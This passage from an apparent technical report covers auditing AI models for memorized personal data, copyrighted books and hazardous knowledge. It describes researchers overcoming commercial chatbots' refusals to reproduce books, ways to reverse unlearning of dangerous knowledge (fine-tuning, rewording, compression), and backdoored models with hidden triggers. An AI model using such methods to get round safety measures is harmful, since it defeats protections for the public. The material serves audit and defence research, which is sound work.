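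The output alone can't prove this happened. The prediction depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every 36-year-old with the same complaints. The auditor needs either copies of the model trained without the patient's record, or a prompt detailed enough to fit only that patient, with similar prompts for people outside the training data as controls. If the model gives tuberculosis a probability of 40% and the copies give it 2% on average, the patient's record accounts for most of the prediction. If the copies also give about 40%, the model is inferring the diagnosis, and deleting the patient's record would not stop it.

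### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has good reason to argue that a model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, addressed this argument in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant for any person in that data:

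- the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that a query would produce the person's data, whether or not the user intended it

The assessment covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Authorities consider the cost and time an attack would take, the available technology, what else the attacker could find out, and who can access the model. They may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use, but they also consider people who might gain access without permission. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice, fail the assessment without any attack because they are designed to reproduce a person's data.

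The EDPB lists attacks that a developer's tests could cover: attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. Passing these tests is evidence that the model resists only the attacks tried. The opinion doesn't define "insignificant" numerically, so an upper bound of 1% on the recovery rate, for instance, has no fixed legal meaning. If an authority reviews the documentation and can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

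This legal question differs slightly from whether the model has memorized something. The EDPB accepts that personal data inferred from a model may be inaccurate, so a wrong diagnosis attached to a real patient could count as personal data even though it was never in the training data. The opinion also doesn't settle how to treat an inference that works equally well on people outside the training data. An auditor should therefore report what the model discloses about the people tested, whether or not it is accurate, alongside the results for the controls.

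### French guidance and the PANAME project

In January 2026, France's data protection authority, CNIL, turned the opinion into a working procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*. The procedure starts with warning signs, including names or exact birth dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters for the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and training without differential privacy. A single sign can make attack tests necessary, and a model with none of them may still have memorized data.

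One of CNIL's examples is a model that predicts lung cancer from exposure to air pollution. Some areas have few patients in the data, and an attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether those patients have cancer. CNIL considers this risk reason enough to run attack tests.

CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In one of its examples, a hospital takes a language model pretrained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed direct identifiers. Simple queries recover personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital may stop there only if it treats the reports as being as easy to extract as the public text. To claim that the reports are safer, it has to run the harder attacks.

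A developer may also learn of an extraction after declaring a model anonymous. The developer should then fix the vulnerability and try to find out whether anyone has exploited it. If the extraction is a data breach likely to put people at risk, the developer must notify CNIL within 72 hours, and must also inform the people concerned if the risk is high. CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. It does not necessarily hold the developer at fault if the original analysis was sound and an unforeseeable new technique made the extraction possible.

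PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) is a French project to build a software library for such tests. According to CNIL's *PANAME* announcement, the library is needed because published research code takes considerable work to adapt for industrial use and no common framework exists for coding the tests. CNIL began the 18-month project in June 2025 with the national cybersecurity agency, a state center of expertise on digital platforms, and a research program led by the computer science institute Inria.

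In early 2026, the partners invited organizations in the EU to try the library on their own models. Applicants use the form in CNIL's call for testers, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), to state what access the library could have to a model's internal values, such as its losses and gradients, and whether they can supply comparison models, which some attacks need. The partners planned to start testing in April and apparently to publish the library in autumn 2026. The library does not appear to have come out by early December, when the 18-month project was ending. A shared library would make results easier to compare, but authorities would still have to decide which recovery rates are insignificant.

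### Health records

Two studies tested models trained on MIMIC-IV, a public research collection of de-identified hospital records. The models treat a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, and predict how it continues.

Tonekaboni and colleagues gave a model either basic facts such as age and sex or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of a patient's record. They removed codes directly related to a sensitive condition, had the model generate many continuations, and flagged the prompt if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. The table shows how many prompts they flagged.

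| Sensitive condition | Basic facts only | 10 codes | 20 codes | 50 codes | Flags that were correct, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0 | 6 | 8 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0 | 49 | 41 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0 | 8 | 11 | 202 | 72% |

Prompts containing only basic facts led to no disclosures by this measure. Longer prompts led to more flags, but a doctor would also guess better after reading more of the history. In one flagged case, the prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which Tonekaboni and colleagues regard as sensible reasoning. In another, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls whom the emergency department soon discharged, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The researchers saw no relevant clue in the prompt and marked the case for further tests.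 But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so this too may be ordinary prediction. An auditor can't reliably tell whether a prompt contains a clue just by reading it.

*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* used control groups instead. Its model was trained on the records of 228,508 patients. The researchers chose 300 of these patients with a depression diagnosis and prompted the model with just enough of the start of each record to match no other training patient. They left the diagnosis out of the prompts and generated 20 continuations per patient. They repeated this with 300 patients with depression from outside the training data and with two matched groups of 300 who had no such diagnosis. The table shows how often the continuations included depression.

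| Patients | In the training data | Outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| With a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model predicted depression more often for patients who had it, whether or not their records were in its training data, which is ordinary prediction. Memorization would have raised the rate for depressed patients in the training data above the rate for those outside it, but the rate was slightly lower, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points. The test could still have missed some memorization, because the prompts were short and in some records the diagnosis may come later than the generated text reached.

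A canary test in the same study was more sensitive. The researchers trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Nothing in a medical history can predict a random label, so any success above chance comes from memorization. Given the rest of the record, the model recovered the labels of training patients with an AUROC of 54.9%, compared with 50.0% for patients outside the training data. The positive control, an overfitted model trained on only 1,000 patients, scored 100%. The full-size model had memorized a little, but the researchers gave it almost the entire record, and the labels it recovered contained no medical information.

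### Movements between places

Mobility models predict where a person will go next based on where they have been. Almost all the private information in their training data is useful for prediction, because the places that make someone predictable, such as home and work, are also the sensitive ones. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) therefore tests whether a model rates a person's actual route as more likely than equally plausible routes elsewhere.

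They used location data from Shanghai, Shenzhen and an urban area in Japan, and trained models on 2,000 three-day trajectories from each, with one location per half hour. They compared each training trajectory with at least 100 unseen ones that had a similar pattern of movement. For example, they would compare someone who travels eight kilometers east every morning and returns in the evening with people who make much the same trip in other parts of the city. A model that had learned only how people commute should rate all the trajectories in a group about equally, so roughly 10% of the training trajectories should rank in the top tenth of their comparison group. The table gives the results for a simple neural network.

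| Data | Training trajectories in the top tenth | Next location predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 67% | 89.7% |
| Shanghai | 21.8% | 73.2% |
| Japan | 88.9% | 18.2% |

All three figures are well above 10%, but the comparison may exaggerate memorization. Kouam and colleagues chose the most central trajectory of each group for training, which might make it easier to predict than the others. The comparison trajectories may also pass through places that rarely appear in the small training set. An auditor could measure both effects by scoring the same trajectories with a model trained on other people's trajectories.

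Kouam and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could extract the trajectories. One attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a trajectory and searches for the rest. The other knows where the person lives and looks for their workplace. In the Shanghai data, trajectories that the model had memorized more strongly were generally easier to extract. The link was weaker in the other data, and for the workplace attack it almost disappeared in some cases.

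As with text, a memorized trajectory may be too improbable to extract. To count as memorized, it only has to be more probable than similar trajectories by other people, but an attacker who knows the first 24 hours still has to recover 96 half-hour steps. An attack can also succeed without memorization, since anyone could guess the movements of a person who stays at home for three days. Neither attack included people outside the training data, so the results don't show how much of the success came from ordinary prediction.

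### A low average and a few exposed people

The EDPB requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average extraction rate is not enough. If an attack always recovers the records of 20 patients out of 228,508 and never recovers anyone else's, the average rate is below 0.01%, but those 20 people have no protection. An auditor who tests a random sample of 3,000 patients has a 77% chance of missing all 20.

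The random labels in the health-record study raise a similar problem. An AUROC of 54.9% could mean that the model memorized a little about many patients or a lot about a few, so the researchers also counted the patients for whom the model favored the correct label by more than a set margin. The excess over chance was 3.6%, or roughly 8,200 people. Few of these cases were strong. The count also can't separate memorized patients from those the model got right by luck.

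A random sample is therefore a poor way to find the worst cases, and it isn't obvious whom to test instead. CNIL expects models to memorize rare and duplicated records first, which agrees with most research on images and text. But in the mobility data, the models memorized people with repetitive routines more strongly than people who often went somewhere new. Testing a planted trajectory of random locations was no substitute for testing real people, because its exposure was far above that of most real trajectories in some models and near the bottom of their range in others. An auditor should therefore test people with unusual records, people whose data appears repeatedly, and people with very regular habits, as well as a random sample.

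A developer with enough computing power can test everyone, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 230 false alarms among 228,508 patients. The developer can check the flagged patients by training a few copies of the model without them and repeating the test. The audit report should give the number of confirmed cases, the average recovery rate, and the highest rate for any one person.

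## Auditing for copyrighted works

A copyright owner usually wants to know how much of a particular work a model has memorized, which an average over the training data doesn't show. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models on 200 books. It found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, the pirated collection described earlier, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

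### Measuring one book

The researchers slid a window along the text of each book:

1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book, use 50 of them as the prompt, and calculate the generation probability of the other 50.
2. Move ten characters forward and repeat until the end of the book.
3. Mark every character that lies in at least one 50-token ending whose probability reaches a threshold τ.
4. Divide the number of marked characters by the length of the book.

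The result is the book's coverage at that threshold, the same kind of measure as the one used earlier for *The Da Vinci Code*.

Suppose a text has 1,000 characters, and three endings reach the threshold. They occupy characters 301–500, 311–510 and 701–900. The first two overlap, so together they cover 210 characters, and the third covers another 200. Coverage is 410 ÷ 1,000, or 41%.

*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters and yields about 27,000 windows. These windows overlap heavily because an outsider doesn't know where the developer's training windows began.

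The main threshold was 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries on average. This is far stricter than the calibrated thresholds described earlier, so it misses weakly memorized text. In books published after Llama 3.1's training, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

Quotations can still mislead an auditor. Microsoft did not train its model Phi 4 on whole in-copyright books, but the test found four small memorized areas in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They contained famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Memorization of these quotations doesn't show that the developer used the book, and Coates does not own them. An auditor should exclude them before calculating coverage.

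### Differences between books and models

The table shows coverage for the two novels contrasted earlier, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | Book | τ = 1% | τ = 10% | τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
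| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

For most of the 200 books, the results in most models were similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. Half of the books were a random sample from Books3. The researchers chose the other half, which included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the results don't estimate how much of Books3 as a whole the models memorized.

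Models of similar size could memorize very different amounts of the same book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. It isn't known whether the Qwen and DeepSeek models were trained on Books3. But Meta used Books3 for every generation of Llama, and newer generations still tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size.

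Coverage also depends on how much of the book the auditor puts in the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The higher figure is better evidence of what the weights encode, but a user would need to supply several pages of the novel to obtain the next two or three sentences.

### Extracting a whole book

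High coverage doesn't show that a user could extract the book from the model. The window method needs at least half of the text for its prompts, and a user who tried a passage 1,000 times would not know which output matched the book. The researchers therefore ran a separate test in which they gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue.

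The model generated 50 tokens at a time by beam search. The software added each new piece to the prompt and dropped the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on, the prompt contained only text the model had written, apart from chapter headings, which the researchers inserted when the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. This produced the near-exact copy of the 304-page book mentioned earlier. Beam search is deterministic, so the same setup produces the same text each time.

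The researchers chose this extreme case because the book's coverage was so high, and they caution that most of the other books they tested would not behave this way.

### Four commercial systems

Commercial systems are harder to test because they rarely reveal token probabilities and often refuse to reproduce books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems on 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each system a short passage from a book's opening, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two systems refused at first, but the researchers overcame the refusals.

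An output of tens of thousands of words rarely matches a book exactly throughout, so they used a measure called near-verbatim recall:

1. Find the runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by at most two words, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if at most ten words separate them, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
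4. Add up the matching words that remain and divide by the length of the book.

The 100-word minimum makes this much stricter than the five-word matches in the dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. It can also miss real copying, since it doesn't count text that comes out in the wrong order. The table shows the results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
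|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments yielded 10% or less, but a low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced was about 3,700.

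As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems were trained. None of them continued its opening correctly, so the test ended before the scoring stage. The control shows that the systems could not guess the opening of a new novel, but it gives no false-positive rate for near-verbatim recall. The missing rate matters little for passages of thousands of words, which chance can't explain. The systems also failed on the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3, so failing to continue an opening doesn't show that a book was missing from the training data.

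Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the systems. They adjusted the settings for each system to get as much text as possible and generally reported the best run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings that discourage repetition considerably altered the recall of *Harry Potter*. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but a more intensive test that started again at each chapter recovered more text. The order in the table also depends on the measure, since Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the longest passage but had a lower recall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fair ranking would need the same books, the same effort and many runs per system.

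The companies have since released newer models, but no whole-book test of them seems to have been published yet. The 2025 results can't replace such a test, because memorization can change greatly from one generation of a model to the next, as it did with Llama, and a company can also change its filters without changing the model.

### What courts have done with such evidence

Copyright cases about AI raise three separate questions: whether the developer could lawfully copy the works for training, whether the trained model contains copies, and whether its outputs are copies. Extraction is most relevant to the last two.

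The first two major US rulings on language models, both issued in June 2025, mainly concerned training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, federal judges held that training a language model on books can be fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the authors who sued had presented no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

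An audit would have helped some of these authors more than others. No tested model reproduced even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Kadrey, the first named plaintiff against Meta. Llama 3.1 70B memorized much of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Coates, a plaintiff in the same case, though results varied among his books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* concludes that claims about memorization are poorly suited to class actions, whose members must share the same basic facts.

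Extraction doesn't settle fair use either. The judge in *Kadrey* stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence about the effect on the market for their books. Cooper points out that memorization or extraction does not by itself show that people would use a model's output instead of buying the book. A copy of *Harry Potter* that costs $120 to extract is a poor substitute for a paperback, while one that costs $2.44 is a more plausible substitute, although it is missing almost a quarter of the text.

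A later US decision against a developer did not require extraction. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, a former rival in legal research, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The trial court had rejected Ross's fair use defense mainly because Ross used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to build a competing product.

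In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI. It held that both ChatGPT's model and its outputs contained infringing copies of song lyrics. Simple prompts had been enough to obtain the lyrics. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to Lemley and Cooper.

The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes four infringements: copying for training, memorization in the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognizable copy. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages.

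In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025, the English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. It held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, partly because the weights don't directly store the pixels of the training images. This is true, but it doesn't rule out memorization, since researchers had already recovered 109 training images from one version of the model. Lemley and Cooper note that the two courts considered different kinds of model and saw different evidence, which may explain part of the disagreement.

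Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to overturn the result. The hearing was due in November 2026, and the court appears not to have given a judgment by early December.

A model's outputs can create liability whatever the legal status of its weights. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini system gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court does not have to follow its adviser. For a claim of this kind, an auditor should test the product as the public uses it, including its filters.

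### Whether the weights are a copy

US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work fits this definition. If a short prompt produces pages of a novel, the text must be encoded in the weights, because it could not have come from anywhere else. A compressed file is a copy even though its contents look nothing like the original, and a model can likewise be a copy even though nobody can point to the weights that hold the text.

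When Lemley and Cooper wrote, US courts had not decided whether a model can contain a copy of a work it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect the courts to consider how easily the work can be extracted. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, since one short prompt reliably produces the book. As far as current methods can detect, it does not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense.

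Works that emerge only after hundreds or thousands of attempts are the difficult cases. If 999 of 1,000 outputs are new text, few people would say the model had stored all 999 in advance. Lemley and Cooper argue that it is then hard to say the model had stored the one output that matches a book. They describe such a model as holding ingredients from which someone could make a copy.

They also see the weakness in this argument. A memorized passage might have a probability of 1 in 1,000, while each of the other outputs has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The memorized passage would then rarely appear, but it would still be 100,000 times as likely as any alternative. Beam search might also find it on the first attempt. The legal answer could therefore depend on the auditor's search method, and it could change when someone invents a better one, even though the model's weights stay the same.

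The two legal papers' positions are compatible, because the first concerns what the definition covers and the second predicts how courts will apply it. Lemley and Cooper call their prediction unsatisfying as policy. Cooper co-wrote both legal papers and the two book-extraction studies. Lemley represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

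If a model's weights contain a copy of a copyrighted work, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, so a developer that publishes its weights could face far larger claims than one that keeps them private. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work without proof of actual loss. A court could also order the model destroyed, as the New York Times has requested in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The developer could still argue that the copy is fair use, or that it is too trivial to count because hardly anyone could extract it.

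Others deny that extraction shows that the weights contain a copy. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that extraction depends too much on the prompt and on what the attacker already knows. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain activity. The scan contains information about what the person saw, but a recognizable image appears only after a separate system interprets it. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction uses no separate system, since the model under test produces the text itself. They add that a valid test rules out the prompt as the source.

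The reply is convincing when a short prompt produces a long passage. For weaker cases, an auditor can estimate how much information the attacker has to add. In a novel published after Llama 3.1's training, every 50-token passage had a generation probability below 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Singling out one of these passages from everything the model might write takes at least about 50 bits of information, because log₂(10¹⁵) is about 50. A passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about 10 bits. Most of the difference must come from what the model learned in training, although some passages are easier to predict than others.

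A second objection is legal. Haviv and colleagues cite the legal scholar Oren Bracha, who argues that copyright protects expression, not the physical encoding of a work inside a machine. An audit cannot resolve this objection, because it would apply even if the weights contained every word of a book.

Courts may choose any of these approaches, so an auditor should report coverage at several probabilities and the longest continuous passage. The report should also state how much of the work the prompts contained, which search method the auditor used, how many attempts it took and what they cost. A court that follows Cooper and Grimmelmann would look mainly at coverage, while one that asks how easily the work can be extracted would also need to know about the prompts, attempts and cost.

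## Auditing for dangerous content

Dangerous knowledge is the hardest material to audit because it rarely has one fixed wording. A model can restate a hazardous procedure in new words or piece it together from harmless sources. An extraction test that looks for matching text misses both.

Suppose a developer excludes from the training data a manual on defeating a certain kind of lock. The model may still write working instructions that share no sentence with the manual, because it was trained on text about how manufacturers build such locks and how locksmiths open similar ones. An audit that searches for the manual's text would miss this ability. Such an audit could also overstate the danger, since a model trained on the manual might repeat its title page and safety warnings word for word, which would prove memorization, but be unable to explain any of the steps.

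An auditor therefore has to decide which of three targets to test for:

- a memorized document, such as the manual itself
- a capability, meaning the ability to help with a dangerous task, whatever the model learned it from
- a hidden behavior that someone planted in the model and that appears only in response to certain inputs

For a document, the extraction tests and matched controls described earlier apply unchanged. The other two targets need different methods.

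### Measuring a capability

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. It consists of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

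accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 83% then corresponds to knowing about 77% of the answers, and an accuracy of 44% to knowing about 25%.

WMDP is only an indirect measure of danger. Recognizing the right option is easier than producing the answer, and knowing separate facts is easier than carrying out a procedure. The score also doesn't show which documents the model learned from.

Developers try to lower the score by unlearning, which adjusts a finished model's weights to suppress chosen material while preserving everything else. One common method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on ordinary text close to the original. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the hazardous text.

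*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on three mixture-of-experts models. On Qwen3.5, RMU lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 83.2% to 44.1% and left the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 82.4%. Gradient ascent lowered biosecurity accuracy to 25.0%, the same as guessing, but MMLU fell to 28.1% and the model could no longer solve any school math problems. A low WMDP score is therefore evidence of successful unlearning only if the model can still do other tasks.

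*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning works much better for removing specific data, such as one person's records, than for removing capabilities. A model may rebuild a capability from the harmless knowledge that remains, and removing that knowledge too would damage legitimate research.

### How removed knowledge returns

A model that passes WMDP after unlearning may still have dangerous knowledge in its weights. Researchers have recovered such knowledge by fine-tuning the model, changing the questions, or compressing the weights.

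Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed. This raised the biosecurity accuracy of the Qwen3.5 model unlearned with RMU from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to its 83.2% before unlearning. The model is unlikely to have learned so much biology from data without life-science material, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the unlearning.

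Fine-tuning on hazardous text recovers knowledge faster, but it is weaker evidence that the model had retained that knowledge, because the model could be learning some of it from the text. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) found that a standard unlearning method lost half its effect within 30 steps of such training. To check for new learning, an auditor could give the same training to a similar model that had never seen hazardous material and see whether the unlearned model improves faster.

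An auditor can reword a question without access to the model's weights. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, applied six unlearning methods to three models and then reworded questions the models had stopped answering correctly. On the biosecurity questions, rewording recovered 39.6% of the lost answers after one method and 65.2% after another.

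These figures may include lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues tried several rewordings per question, and three random guesses among four options have a 58% chance of including the right one. Their questions about news articles and the Harry Potter books are better evidence because they had no answer options. Rewording recovered an average of 51.2% of the lost answers about the news and 30.7% of those about the books. But the researchers used the original model to choose the rewordings, and an outsider may not have that model.

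Questions can also approach a fact indirectly. A model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality may still name the continent his country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of indirect question and measured forgetting as

forgetting = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

One unlearning method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, achieved 63.5% forgetting on questions that link two facts in a chain, but only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. The test covered general facts and Harry Potter, so it shows a weakness of the unlearning methods but does not measure how much hazardous knowledge leaks.

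Compression can undo unlearning by accident. Many people run models in a compressed form that stores each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 values. Suppose two neighboring values are 0.0100 and 0.0108, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.0102 to 0.0101. Compression rounds both to 0.0100, so the change disappears. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) estimates that unlearning typically changes each weight of Llama 3.1 8B by about a millionth, while the gap between stored values is over 800 times as large.

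In their tests, compression raised the biosecurity accuracy of models unlearned with gradient-based methods. The paper gives the increase as up to 5 percentage points in one place and 6 to 7 in another. Either figure is small for a process that supposedly erases nearly every change, so rounding can't be the whole explanation. Qian and colleagues measured much larger effects on general facts. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, compression recovered 85.7% of the lost answers to direct questions, but only 4.0% after another method. An auditor should therefore test the compressed version that people will use as well as the original.

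### Methods that hold up better

Some newer methods resist particular kinds of recovery. Sadhu and colleagues designed one that concentrates the changes in about 3% of the weights and makes each change large enough to survive rounding. On Llama 3.1 8B, compression then lowered biosecurity accuracy by another 4 points instead of raising it.

Ronchetti's method changes the weights only in ways that barely affect harmless questions from the same field. It resisted recovery throughout 100 steps of training on hazardous text. However, one version had lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1% in one model and from 38.4% to 31.5% in another, so there was little to recover.

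Jin and colleagues tried to move the hazardous knowledge into a removable part of the model. Their method, REX, has four steps:

1. Add new subnetworks, called experts, to a mixture-of-experts model.
2. Train the model further, so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the original ones.
3. Remove the new experts before releasing the model.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

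The table compares REX with RMU alone on the biosecurity questions.

| Model | Original accuracy | RMU | RMU, after fine-tuning | REX | REX, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

REX kept much more of its effect on all three models. Other results suggest that the removable experts held much of the knowledge. Putting them back into the unlearned Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. On Intern-S2, removing them lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. But the last step, ordinary RMU, lowered Intern-S2's accuracy further, from 64.3% to 29.6%, which may be why that model recovered the most.

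The comparison also favors REX because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX models with the new experts still attached, so the experts could absorb returning knowledge, and removed them afterwards. That is a realistic test for a developer who finishes training before release, but it doesn't cover the case where someone downloads the released model, which no longer has those experts, and fine-tunes it.

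A developer can also filter hazardous documents out of the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into models with downloadable weights. Fine-tuning can't restore knowledge the model never had, although it can still teach it. But filtering requires training a new model, may miss documents, and doesn't stop a model from using a hazardous document pasted into the prompt. It also leaves in harmless sources from which a model might rebuild the capability. Filtering helps auditors because the developer can let them inspect the filtered data, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on any attack.

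### Searching for a hidden trigger

A model with a planted behavior, called a backdoor, acts normally until its input contains a trigger. It might write safe code for every request except those that mention a certain year. An ordinary capability test will miss the behavior unless the test happens to include the trigger.

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that activates a backdoor. If B is the suspected behavior, the search looks for the pattern t that maximizes

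average over prompts p of Pr[B, given t and p]

Unlike ordinary model inversion, this search looks for an addition that changes the model's response to many different inputs. It can work well on a classifier with few classes, because the auditor can test each class in turn as the suspected behavior. The search is harder on a language model, which has far more possible outputs and can have long triggers. With 24,000 candidate tokens, there are 576 million possible two-token triggers.

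For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to test such searches. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Searches that used gradients to adjust a string of tokens never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. These strings resemble the false reconstructions of faces described earlier.

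A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens, along with the planted trigger, into around 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the behavior appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had included the trigger in the list, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. An auditor could test every single token this way, but there are too many possible phrases to test them all.

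High-ranking candidates can also be false alarms. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens switched the label on unsafe requests to "safe". In another case, so many other tokens worked that the real trigger ranked 345th. A model that misbehaves this easily is a concern anyway, but the misbehavior is little evidence of a planted trigger.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from knowledge of the unwanted behavior and looked for its triggers by analyzing the model's internals. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

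### Triggers in memorized training data

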